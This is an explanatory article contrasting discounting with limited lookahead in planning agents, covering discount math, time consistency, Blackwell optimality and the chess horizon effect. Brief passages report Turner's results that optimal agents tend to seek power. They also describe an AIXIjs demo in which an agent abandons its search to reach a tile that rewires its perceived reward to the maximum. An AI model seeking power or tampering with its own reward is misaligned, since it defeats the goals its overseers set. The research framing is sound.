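# Discounting and Limited Lookahead: Two Kinds of Farsightedness in Agents

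## What it means for an agent to be farsighted

In economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a household saving for retirement, a chess program, or a robot crossing a room. An agent is farsighted, in the everyday sense, to the extent that the distant consequences of its actions affect its choices. An agent can be less farsighted for two different reasons. It may give later rewards little weight, as set by a number called the discount factor, and so choose a small benefit soon over a large one much later. Or it may be unable to work out distant consequences because it can plan or search only a limited number of steps ahead, and so never consider the large benefit.

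People call an agent short-sighted whether it discounts future benefits heavily or looks only a few steps ahead, and the two kinds of agent often act the same way. They respond differently to information, though. Learning that an action leads to a distant benefit may change what an agent with limited lookahead does, because it gives the benefit full weight but hadn't found it. The same information makes no difference to an agent that had already considered the benefit and discounted it too heavily for it to affect the choice.

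### States, actions and rewards

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from reward. The theory describes the world as a set of states, the situations an agent can be in. In each state the agent picks an action, which brings a reward, a number, and leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. Researchers call this structure a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

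Suppose an agent at the foot of a hill can take one of two actions. "Cash" gives a reward of 1 immediately and ends the episode. "Climb" gives no reward at first, leads past three ledges, and gives a reward of 10 at the summit, four steps later.

A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. "Take the cash" is one policy here, and "climb, and keep climbing" is another. A value function estimates the total future reward the agent can expect from a state. The middle ledge on the hill gives no reward itself, but it has a high value because the reward of 10 is only two steps further on.

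### The discount factor

The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so a reward r that arrives t steps from now counts as γᵗ × r. Adding up the whole future gives the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. An agent with discount factor γ prefers the course of action with the highest expected return. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the closer γ is to 1, the less a delay matters. Patience here means the weight an agent gives to later rewards it knows about, so an agent with a high γ is patient.

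We can work out the values on the hill backwards from the top. With γ = 0.99, the summit is worth 10, the three ledges below it are worth 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7 from highest to lowest, and the climb from the foot is worth 9.6. With γ = 0.5, the corresponding values are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, calls an agent with γ close to zero "short-sighted". It also gives a reason for discounting that doesn't depend on preferences. If a task never ends, the plain sum of its rewards can grow without limit, but if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the discounted return stays finite. For example, an agent that receives 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99 and 2 when γ = 0.5. A researcher may therefore choose γ partly for mathematical convenience, so its value doesn't always reflect a considered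 view about how much the future matters.

The term "discount rate" is a trap for anyone who reads across fields. Economists use it for a different number, ρ (rho). In the standard economic model, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue set it out in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002), well-being t periods ahead has the weight (1/(1 + ρ))ᵗ. The two numbers are therefore linked by

γ = 1/(1 + ρ)

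and they run in opposite directions. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to a ρ of about 1 percent per step, and a γ of 0.5 to a ρ of 100 percent. Some AI researchers, however, call γ itself the discount rate. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) do so in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a mathematical study of when agents with many different goals would all gain from keeping their options open. A "high discount rate" thus means impatience in an economics journal and patience in their theorems. Economists have a discount factor too, which they and game theorists usually write δ (delta). The economists Gabaix and Laibson define it by an exchange: δ units of well-being now are worth as much as one unit in the next period. That is γ under another letter.

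### Lookahead depth

Lookahead depth, k, is the number of future steps whose consequences an agent works out before it acts, so an agent with a high k has long foresight. To look ahead, the agent needs a model of its environment that predicts the state and reward that will follow each action. It traces the possible sequences of actions from the present state up to step k, adds up the discounted rewards along each one, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

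Something has to stand for whatever comes after step k. A planner gives each of the last states it reaches a leaf value, an estimate of everything beyond that state. A chess program that searches six moves deep and then counts the pieces on the board uses the piece count as its leaf value. The crudest choice is zero, which treats the future after step k as empty. The planner's score for a course of action is then the return with its tail cut off:

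r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵏrₖ

Both γ and k appear in this expression, but they can be set independently. A designer can set γ to 0.99 and k to 2, or choose a low γ and a high k. The length of the task is separate from both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists tasks that last a fixed number of steps separately from endless tasks with discounted rewards. An agent with any k can face either kind, so it may plan three steps at a time in a task that runs for a thousand.

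### Four agents at the foot of the hill

Suppose four agents face the choice between cash and climb, each with one of two discount factors and one of two lookahead depths. The leaf value is zero, and an agent with a lookahead of k counts rewards up to and including step k.

| γ | k | Score for cash | Score for climb | Choice | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 1 | 9.6 | Climb | The 10 is in view and keeps most of its weight |
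| 0.99 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Cash | The 10 lies beyond step 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.625 | Cash | The 10 is in view, at a sixteenth of its weight |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Cash | The 10 is out of view and would weigh too little anyway |

Three of the four agents take the cash, for different reasons. The patient agent with k = 2 would value the climb at 9.6 if it planned as far as the summit. Its planning stops two steps short, so it values the climb at 0. It would still take the cash with k = 3 and would climb with k = 4. The impatient agent with k = 10 plans all the way to the summit, but it multiplies the reward of 10 by 0.5⁴ and so values the climb at less than 1.

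Only the patient agent is making a mistake by its own standard. With γ = 0.99, it values the climb at 9.6, but it takes the reward of 1. The impatient agent gets what its discount factor ranks highest. An observer may think γ = 0.5 is a foolish discount factor, but that is an objection to what the agent values, and more computing power would not address that objection.

Over an infinite future, steps 0 to k carry a fraction 1 − γᵏ⁺¹ of the total discount weight, and an agent that looks only k steps ahead ignores the remaining γᵏ⁺¹. The agent with γ = 0.99 and k = 2 ignores about 97 percent of the weight, while the agent with γ = 0.5 and k = 10 ignores 1/2,048 of it.

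The last agent in the table plans too few steps ahead and also discounts the 10 too heavily, so it would still take the cash if only one of these changed. It climbs the hill only if it becomes more patient and plans further ahead. An observer can't distinguish the three agents that take the cash from this single choice, and would have to vary the size and distance of the rewards to tell them apart.

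Published examples usually vary either γ or k and omit the other. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) use a fork much like the hill, where one branch gives a reward of 10 at once and the other leads to a reward of 200 weighted by γ⁴. At γ = 0.4, the later reward is worth 5.12, so the agent takes the 10. At γ = 0.5, it is worth 12.5, so the agent goes for the later reward. The calculation includes the whole of both branches, so k does not affect the choice.

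*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example similar to the impatient agent with full foresight. Six positions lie in a row with a goal at one end, and each move goes one position left or right. The goal is reachable, but the optimal solution under discounted costs can fail to go there. Discounting turns the infinite cost of wandering forever into a finite sum, which can be lower than the cost of reaching the goal. More lookahead would not help, because an optimal solution already takes the entire future into account.

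### The 2019 exchange

A short and unusually clear statement of the distinction comes from a comment thread. In 2019 Alexander Turner, first author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wrote a follow-up post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. The post warned that agents do not always head for the state with the most power, meaning the ability to achieve goals in general, because that state may be too far out of the way. Its example was a student who can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to a trade school, which leads to a third and still allows college afterwards. Trade school keeps more options open, but if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, two in three students do best to go straight to college.

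A reader tried to restate the theorem in terms of farsightedness by comparing an agent at the limit of farsightedness with one that had γ = 1/2. The reader took the theorem to mean that an agent seeks out powerful states as far ahead as its farsightedness extends and ignores any beyond that. This reading treats γ as a distance beyond which the agent sees nothing.

Turner replied that farsightedness in the theorems refers only to the discount factor γ. A reward r that arrives k steps ahead counts as γᵏr, and the theorems assume that the agent computes the optimal policy for its reward function and γ, with no limit on how far it can plan. Turner suggested that the reader had in mind a second, more intuitive notion, in which an agent can work out policies only "within a k-neighborhood" of its current state. Turner agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for such an agent. The reader accepted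 the correction and admitted to having conflated the discount factor with "vision of possible states in a landscape".

The reader was still confused, though, and later in the same reply said that the value of an ever more distant state shrinks towards zero "until it actually is zero". Under discounting, the value never reaches zero when γ is above 0. At γ = 0.5, a reward twenty steps away keeps roughly a millionth of its weight, so a reward of two million at that distance is still worth more than a reward of 1 now. A lookahead limit does produce a true zero. With k = 2 and a leaf value of zero, a reward at step 3 can't affect the agent's choice, however large it is.

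### Why the two are easy to mix up

Like the reader in that thread, reinforcement learning researchers routinely describe γ in the language of planning. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) write that the discount factor "articulates the planning horizon of the agent", and the shallowness in their title comes from a low γ. Samiei and colleagues write of "the planning horizon γ", although the agents in their grid-world experiments do not plan by looking ahead but learn a table of action values by trial and error. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement-learning agents, defines a horizon from the discount function alone, then describes it as how far ahead the agent "can plan" while still taking a set share of the available return into account.

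Several of these works quantify farsightedness. *POMRL* (2022), a study of agents that plan with imperfect models, gives the "effective planning horizon" as 1/(1 − γ), which equals the discounted return from a reward of 1 per step forever. In the hill example, this measure ranks the two agents in the opposite order from the number of steps they plan. The agent with γ = 0.5 and k = 10 plans ten steps but has an effective planning horizon of 2, while the agent with γ = 0.99 and k = 2 plans two steps but has a horizon of 100.

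The usage has some basis, because a low γ does limit how far ahead it is worth planning. An agent with γ = 0.5 gains almost nothing from an eleventh step of lookahead unless the rewards at that distance are enormous. At zero, the two notions lead to the same behavior, since an agent with γ = 0 and an agent with k = 0 and a zero leaf value both act only on the immediate reward. But 1/(1 − γ) measures only how far ahead it is worth planning, not how far ahead the agent can plan.

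Economics also merged caring about the future with foreseeing it. Frederick and colleagues recount that the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, writing in 1889, traced people's neglect of the future partly to an "inadequate power to imagine and to abstract". In 1930, Irving Fisher still listed "foresight", the ability to imagine future wants, as a separate item among the personal causes of time preference. In 1937, Paul Samuelson published a five-page article whose model combined all such causes into a single number, ρ. Economists adopted the model almost at once, despite Samuelson's own doubts. Fisher's foresight differs somewhat from lookahead depth, because it is more about imagining what one will want than calculating where one's actions lead, but both concern what an agent can see rather than how much the agent cares. Gabaix and Laibson have since reopened the question with a model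 in which people who forecast the future poorly may act as if they were impatient even when they are not.

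## How a discount factor changes what an agent prefers

Samuelson's model combined every reason for favoring the present into one number, so a given γ can represent different things. It may express impatience, or a researcher may have chosen it to keep an infinite sum finite. It can also represent the chance of surviving each step, for an agent that has no impatience and wants the largest undiscounted total it can get.

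### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Suppose that after every reward there is a chance of 1 − γ that everything stops, perhaps because the agent breaks down or the game ends. The agent always gets r₀. It gets r₁ only if it survives one round, which has probability γ, and r₂ only if it survives two, which has probability γ². Its expected total, with no discounting, is therefore

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

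which is the discounted sum again. An impatient agent with γ = 0.99 that will live forever and a perfectly patient agent with a 1 percent risk of stopping at each step rank every course of action in the same way.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, offer this as a philosophical justification for geometric discounting, in which weights shrink by the same factor at every step. They also describe using no discount function and instead including any risk of delay in the description of the environment. That allows more complicated attitudes to time, but the designer then has no single parameter for making the agent more or less short-sighted. The equivalence holds only if the risk is the same at every step and the agent can't affect it. An agent that could make itself safer would have a reason to do so, and a fixed γ leaves that reason out.

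### How far the weight reaches

Random stopping gives a natural measure of how far ahead the weight extends. The agent always collects a first reward, collects a second with probability γ, a third with probability γ², and so on. Adding up these probabilities gives the number of rewards it can expect to collect:

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

This mean horizon is what *POMRL* calls the effective planning horizon. Rewards beyond it still carry a good deal of the weight. At γ = 0.99, the mean horizon is 100, but the first 100 rewards carry only about 63 percent of the total weight.

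Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, uses a stricter measure. The ε-effective horizon is the smallest number of steps that leaves no more than a fraction ε of the weight for everything afterwards. Under geometric discounting the first k rewards carry 1 − γᵏ of the weight, so k has to be large enough that γᵏ ≤ ε, which means

k ≥ ln ε / ln γ

With ε = 0.01, the horizon is 7 rewards at γ = 0.5, 44 at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

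A large enough reward beyond the horizon can still decide the choice, so neither measure is a cut-off. Ignoring rewards beyond the horizon is fairly safe only if rewards have an upper limit. Leike assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and measures value as a weighted average of rewards. Ignoring everything after the ε-effective horizon then changes a policy's value by at most ε, though this could still reverse the order of two policies whose values are very close.

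### Keeping to a plan

An agent can abandon a plan without learning anything new, depending on its discount function, the rule that gives each delay its weight. Suppose an agent has to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1.5 that comes one step later. It either faces this choice now or knows it will face it in five steps. The table gives the present value of each reward for an agent with γ = 0.6 and for an agent whose weights follow 1/(1 + t), a simple case of hyperbolic discounting.

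| Weights | When the 1 is available | Value of the 1 | Value of the 1.5 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6ᵗ | Now | 1 | 0.9 | The 1 |
| 0.6ᵗ | In five steps | 0.078 | 0.070 | The 1 |
| 1/(1 + t) | Now | 1 | 0.75 | The 1 |
| 1/(1 + t) | In five steps | 0.167 | 0.214 | The 1.5 |

The geometric agent prefers the 1 both times, because a delay of five steps multiplies both values by 0.6⁵ and leaves their ratio unchanged. The hyperbolic agent initially plans to wait for the 1.5, but after five steps the 1 is available immediately, and the agent takes it. Under 1/(1 + t), one more step of waiting halves the weight of a reward that is available now but reduces the weight of a reward five steps away by only a seventh.

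Many people's preference between two rewards reverses as the rewards get closer. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting is one explanation, though noisy forecasts of the future can produce the same pattern.

An agent is time-consistent if the passing of time alone never changes its plans. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this requires the agent's later weights to match its original ones, apart from a constant multiple. If the weights also depend only on the length of the delay, each must be the same multiple of the one before, so they must take the form γᵗ. This is geometric discounting, which the economist Robert Strotz had shown in 1955 to be the only time-consistent rule of this kind.

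Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested different discount functions in a simulated agent that already knew the rules of its world. At any step the agent could take a reward of 4. If it chose the other action six times in a row, it got 1,000. The geometric and hyperbolic agents searched ten steps ahead, which was far enough to find the 1,000, so differences in their behavior came from the discounting. Over 200 steps, geometric agents with γ of 0.4 or less always took the 4 and collected 792, while those with γ of 0.6 or more collected 33,000. At γ = 0.5 the agent wavered, probably because of small errors in the search. The researchers never found a geometric agent departing from the plan it had just made.

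At one of the eleven hyperbolic settings, the agent departed from its plan at every step. It always planned to take the 4 now and set out for the 1,000 on the next step. After 200 steps it still hadn't set out, and it had collected the same 792 as the most impatient agents.

A discount function can even keep an agent from ever collecting a reward. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that gives full weight to this step and the next and no weight to anything later. It can collect a single payment at any step, and the payment rises the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The agent always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 would wait twice and take the 3/4. A planner with γ = 1, k = 1 and a leaf value of zero would also wait forever, because its planning gives rewards the same weights as the first agent's discount function.

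The random-stopping reading gives hyperbolic discounting a more sensible origin. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that hyperbolic weights are a mixture of geometric ones. For 1/(1 + t), the mixture is a plain average over every γ from 0 to 1:

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

So an agent that faces a constant risk of stopping, but has no idea how large the risk is, should start out with hyperbolic weights and still keep to its plan. Surviving five steps is evidence that the risk is low, and by Bayes' rule it raises the agent's estimated chance of surviving the next step from 1/2 to 6/7. The agent then values the 1.5 at about 1.29 and goes on waiting. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) makes the general point that an agent in this position should adapt its preferences as the expected risk falls. The hyperbolic agent in the table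 reverses its choice because it returns to its original weights at every step instead of updating them after surviving.

### Weights that belong to dates

A discount function can also assign weights to dates instead of delays. In Leike's thesis, a reward at step 50 has the same weight whether the agent is at step 1 or step 49. Every discount function of this kind is therefore time-consistent, but the functions differ in how the agent's horizon changes as it gets older.

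| Discount function | Weight of a reward at step t | Steps that carry 99 percent of the remaining weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | Equal up to step m, then 0 | 99 percent of the steps left |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 0.9ᵗ | 44 at every age |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√t)/√t | Grows roughly with √t |
| Power, β = 2 | 1/t² | About 99t |

Under power discounting, an agent has a horizon of about 990 steps at step 10 and about 9,900 steps at step 100. Lattimore and Hutter remark that people also tend to become less short-sighted with age. A designer who uses power discounting doesn't have to pick one horizon for the agent's whole life, but the agent will be much less patient when it is young than when it is old.

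### When a different γ means a different choice

Raising γ doesn't always change what an agent should do. If the agent can go straight to any state and stay there, its best policy is to head for the state with the highest reward, whatever its γ. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, an early version of their paper on power-seeking, worked out exactly when γ can matter. Their theorem covers worlds without chance in which each state has its own reward. For γ to affect the choice under at least one assignment of rewards, the agent must be able to move to either of two states, A and B, where B leads in one step to a state C that A does not lead to. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

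- The agent can't move directly to C from where it is now.
- A leads neither back to itself nor to B.

If the agent cannot reach C directly, rewards of 0.1 on A and 1 on C make it choose between a little now and more later. If it can reach C directly but can neither stay at A nor go from A to B, rewards of 1 on A, 0.99 on B and 0.9 on C have the same effect. Choosing A gives a reward of 1 and then nothing on the following step, whereas going to B and then C gives a total reward of 1.89. An agent with γ close to zero still chooses A.

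Even where γ matters, more patience doesn't always favor the course whose rewards come later. Samiei and colleagues describe a fork where the left branch pays 10 at once, while the right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is therefore worth

50γ − 50γ²

This comes to 4.5 at γ = 0.1, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and 4.5 again at γ = 0.9. The agent goes right when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, and left otherwise. A very impatient agent gives the 50 too little weight to wait for it. With a moderate γ, the 50 counts for much more than the loss that follows. A very patient agent gives the two nearly equal weight, so they nearly cancel.

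In a deterministic world with |S| states, an agent's preference between two policies can switch at most 2|S| − 2 times as the discount factor γ varies. A fixed policy eventually enters a loop, so its value is a ratio of polynomials in γ. Two policies therefore have equal value only where a polynomial of degree at most 2|S| − 1 has a root. A polynomial has no more roots than its degree, and one root here is always γ = 0, which leaves at most 2|S| − 2 possible switches. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the true limit is |S| − 1.

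### Blackwell optimality

Since there are finitely many switches, the agent's choice stays the same after the last one, however patient it becomes. The mathematician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in 1962. A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) outlines the proof that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the result as dividing the range of γ into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The fork has three segments, and going left is Blackwell-optimal.

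The Blackwell threshold is the value of γ above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. It is about 0.72 in the fork, but it can be much closer to 1. An agent choosing between a reward of 0.995 now and a reward of 1 on the next step should wait only if its γ is above 0.995. Raising the smaller reward toward 1 raises the threshold too, so no single γ below 1 is high enough for every reward function.

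Whole-number rewards rule out that example, but the threshold can still be very close to 1. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) report in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* that when outcomes depend partly on chance, the mean horizon at the threshold can be on the order of 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states. With 60 states, that is roughly a million steps, or a γ of about 0.999999. The usual methods for computing an optimal policy also take longer as the mean horizon grows, so always choosing a γ this close to 1 isn't practical.

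### Average reward as the limit

At γ = 1, an endless sum of rewards usually has no finite value, but the average reward per step often does. When γ is below 1, the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying a discounted value by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards. As γ approaches 1, the weights even out and the weighted average approaches the plain long-run average. Turner and colleagues note that in a world without chance, the limit for an optimal agent is the average reward around the best loop it can reach.

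Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) bound the difference in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*. The discounted value of a policy with long-run average reward λ is within τ of λ/(1 − γ), where τ is the policy's reward averaging time, which measures how slowly its running average settles down. For example, a policy that earns nothing for ten steps and then 1 per step forever has λ = 1 and τ = 10. Its discounted value is 90.4 instead of 100 at γ = 0.99, and 990 instead of 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The ten empty steps never lower the discounted value by more than 10, while that value keeps growing as γ approaches 1, so in the limit they don't affect the average.

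A million empty steps would not change the average either, so the average can miss differences between policies. A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest possible average reward, but *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out that a policy with the highest average reward may not be Blackwell-optimal. If nothing follows the last payment in the fork, both branches have a long-run average of zero, although the left branch pays 10 in total and the right branch pays nothing. Allamigeon and colleagues treat average reward as the weakest in a series of increasingly strict criteria. The next criterion would rank the two branches by their totals, and a policy that meets all the criteria is Blackwell-optimal.

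An agent can also move towards the average gradually. Dong and colleagues designed a learning agent whose γ rises as it gathers data, partly because a lower γ can suit an agent that still knows little about its world. Its mean horizon grows with the fifth root of time, so the horizon doubles only when the agent has run 32 times as long. In their example, an agent runs a service station where each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 per step, while slow service is free but damages the station's reputation, which reduces later arrivals. The best policy is to serve everyone fast, which earns an average profit of $0.50 per step. Two simpler agents stayed with slow service, but the learning agent eventually discovered that its choices affected how many customers came, and its profits rose.

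## How a limit on lookahead changes what an agent can choose

The theory of optimal policies assumes an agent that can work out even the distant consequences of every policy. In a large world, no agent can do this. A common alternative is to look a limited number of steps ahead, take one action, and plan again.

### One round of planning

A depth-limited planner builds a tree of the states it could reach within k steps, assigns values to the leaves, then works backwards to the current state. Each earlier state gets the value of its best action, which is the reward for that action plus the discount factor γ times the value of the next state. If chance affects the outcome, the planner averages over the possible next states. In a two-player game, it assumes the opponent will pick the move that is worst for the planner.

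A planner with γ = 0.9, k = 1 and a leaf value of zero can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 2 now and then a choice between 1 and 3. Going right gives nothing now and then a choice between 6 and 4. The planner discounts the better later reward on each branch and adds it to the immediate one, which gives 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 for left and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for right. It therefore goes right, intending to take the 6.

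The planner then discards the rest of the plan and starts again from its new state. The tree now extends one step further, and the planner finds that nothing follows the 6, while the 4 leads to a reward of 5. Since 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5, which is more than 6, it takes the 4. A geometric discounter with full foresight would never have changed its plan like this. Control engineers call the method model predictive control. They also call it receding-horizon control, because the end of the plan moves further into the future each time the agent acts.

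The computation needed to look ahead grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each state offers b actions, an agent has b states to examine one step ahead, b² two steps ahead and bᵏ at step k. An agent with ten actions has a million states to examine at step 6, and each further step takes about ten times as much computation.

### How much a planner can miss

If every reward lies between 0 and some maximum R, the rewards after step k can add at most

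γᵏ⁺¹R + γᵏ⁺²R + … = γᵏ⁺¹R / (1 − γ)

to the value of a state. This truncation bound is the most that a planner with a leaf value of zero can underestimate a value. Granzotto (2019), in *Near-optimal control of discrete-time nonlinear systems with stability guarantees*, a doctoral thesis, proves the same bound for costs. A planner with better leaf values does better: if they are wrong by at most e, the error at the root is at most γᵏ⁺¹e.

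The table applies the bound to rewards between 0 and 1. The last two columns give the number of rewards a planner must count to reduce the error to 0.1, and the number of action sequences of that length with two actions to choose from at each step.

| γ | Highest possible return | Most that k = 10 can miss | Rewards to count | Action sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.001 | 5 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.1 | 44 | About 18 trillion |
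| 0.99 | 100 | 89.5 | 688 | About 10²⁰⁷ |

So the more patient an agent is, the further it has to search to do well by its own standard.

### Sparse sampling

Random outcomes make the tree larger still, because a single action may lead to thousands of different states. In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) found a way to plan without examining them all. Their algorithm needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. It tries each action C times from the current state, then does the same from every state it reached, and so on to depth H. It assigns the leaves a value of zero, averages over the C samples for each action, and passes the best average back up the tree.

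The tree has on the order of (bC)ᴴ nodes, regardless of the number of states in the world. C samples can give a good estimate of an action's average value, which is all the planner needs, even though they may give a very poor picture of where the action can lead.

The algorithm sets the depth H from γ and the allowed error. H has to be greater than in the table because the planner may make a slightly wrong choice at every step, and the losses add up. If each action falls short of the best by at most β, the total loss can reach β/(1 − γ). For a total loss of no more than 0.1, with rewards of at most 1, the theorem's formula gives a depth of 9 at γ = 0.5, 101 at γ = 0.9 and 1,742 at γ = 0.99. The width C given by the theorem is also far too large for practical use. At γ = 0.9 with two actions, it is more than 8 trillion.

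A planner can avoid some of this computation. Kearns and colleagues suggest taking fewer samples deeper in the tree, where discounting shrinks the effect of errors, and one such scheme reduces the running time to its square root. A planner can also merge branches that reach the same state at the same depth. If only N states are reachable, the merged tree has at most about N × H nodes, so deep planning takes little computation when N is small.

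No planner that relies on a simulator alone can avoid exponential growth in every world. The proof uses a tree of depth H in which each state offers two actions and only one final state gives a reward. Nothing in the earlier states indicates where the reward is, so the planner has to try on the order of 2ᴴ paths to find it. H grows as the discount factor γ approaches 1, so greater patience makes the problem harder for any such planner.

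### A sharp cut-off

As on the hill, a planner with a leaf value of zero ignores any reward beyond step k, however large. A demonstration in *AIXIjs* shows how abruptly behavior can change at this limit. An agent that planned six steps ahead was searching a grid for a tile that dispensed rewards. A second tile would modify the agent so that everything it perceived carried the maximum reward. The agent explored normally until it was within six steps of the second tile, then stopped looking for the dispenser and went straight there.

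### The horizon effect

A planner's own actions can also push events past the limit. Berliner called the resulting errors the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). Tony Marsland, a computer-chess researcher quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, describes how the program inserts delaying moves until an inevitable loss falls beyond its maximum search depth.

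ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* gives a classic example from Berliner's doctoral thesis. Any human player can see that Black's pawns are certain to capture White's bishop, but the program looks ahead only about three half-moves (single turns by one player).

In a simplified version, suppose Black will capture White's bishop, worth three pawns, on the second half-move. White can first advance a pawn that attacks Black's queen, and Black's best reply is to take the pawn. White then makes another move, and Black takes the bishop on the fourth half-move. A program that searches three half-moves calculates a loss of 3 if it does nothing and a loss of 1 if it advances the pawn. It therefore advances the pawn and loses both the pawn and the bishop, a total loss of 4.

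An impatient player with full foresight might make the same sacrifice. If its discount factor γ is below about 0.82 per half-move, delaying the loss of the bishop by two half-moves is worth more than the pawn. The chess program doesn't discount, so it gives up a pawn for a delay that is worth nothing to it.

Berliner traced the errors to an interaction between the rules for ending the search and the function that scores the final positions. Counting the pieces is a poor way to score a position when one of them is about to be captured. Chess programs therefore use quiescence search, which continues past the normal limit until no captures or similar threats remain. They also extend the search after checks. These measures reduce the effect, but a slower threat can still lie just beyond the point where the search stops.

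### When deeper search gives worse moves

Deeper search has almost always produced stronger programs in chess and checkers. But Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, described an infinite class of games in which searching deeper makes decisions increasingly random. Zuckerman recounts that Beal independently discovered such games at about the same time.

Nau (1982) investigated the causes. A program usually estimates the values of the leaves and then passes them back as if they were correct. This can multiply errors, as a small calculation shows. Suppose every position is a win or a loss for the player to move, and the program's estimate of any position is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of its other estimates. Each player has two moves, and a player in a winning position has exactly one that wins.

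Suppose a program misjudges each position it evaluates 10 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. A position is lost if both moves lead to wins for the opponent. If the program evaluates those two resulting positions instead of the original, it misjudges the original whenever either estimate is wrong, which happens 19 percent of the time. For a position with one winning move, the error rate falls slightly, to 9 percent, but the players' roles reverse at the next level and the two kinds of error combine. The program misjudges about 17 percent of positions after looking two levels ahead, about 27 percent after four, and between 35 and 38 percent after six, so it would be more accurate if it evaluated the original position directly.

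The result depends on the game's structure. If both moves win whenever a player is in a winning position, two levels of search reduce the error from 10 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. Nau and colleagues later proposed that pathology depends on the number of moves available, how similar the values of neighboring positions are, and how finely the evaluation function distinguishes positions. In chess, nearby positions tend to have related values, which helps explain why deeper search usually improves play.

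This pathology can also occur without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* studies it in a single agent finding its way across maps from commercial computer games. A planner that picks the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too high, and a deeper search gives it more estimates to pick from.

### A prize that the agent keeps postponing

A planner can fail to carry out its plans even when its model is perfect and every number in its tree is correct. Suppose an agent can take a prize of 10 at any step, which ends the task, or wait one step and receive 0.1. If an undiscounted planner with a leaf value of zero takes the prize at step j, its total is

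10 + 0.1j

This is highest at j = k, the last step in the tree. For any finite k of at least 1, the planner therefore waits, collects 0.1 and plans again. The last step in the tree is now one step later, so the planner waits again. Every plan ends with taking the prize, but the planner never takes it. A planner with k = 0 would take the prize immediately, since 10 is more than 0.1.

Discounting can prevent the delay. At γ = 0.9, taking the prize now is worth 10, and waiting one step first is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1. Longer delays are worth even less, so the planner takes the prize at once, whatever the value of k. Taking the prize now and waiting one step are worth the same at γ = 0.99. Above that, the planner keeps waiting.

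Whether waiting is a mistake depends on how long the task lasts. In an endless task, the small rewards add up to more than the prize after 100 steps, so an undiscounted agent with unlimited foresight would wait too. If the task ends after step 50 but the planner's model doesn't include this, the planner never takes the prize and collects 0.1 on each of 51 steps, for a total of 5.1. If the model includes the end date, the same planner waits until step 50 and takes the prize then because no later step remains, for a total of 15.

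A limit on lookahead can be a window that moves with the agent or a fixed end date. A moving window gives full weight to rewards up to k steps away and none to later ones, so, like other non-geometric weights, it can lead an agent to abandon its plans. A fixed end date ties the weights to dates instead of delays, so the agent keeps to its plans. But in some repeated games, a moving window can sustain cooperation that a fixed end date would undermine.

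### Other limits on planning

Two planners with the same k can differ greatly in how well they search. Many planners use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a limited number of possible futures instead of expanding the full tree. *AIXIjs* sets the discount function, the planning horizon and the number of simulations separately. In one experiment, an agent that already knew how its world worked couldn't find the reward dispenser when it ran very few simulations.

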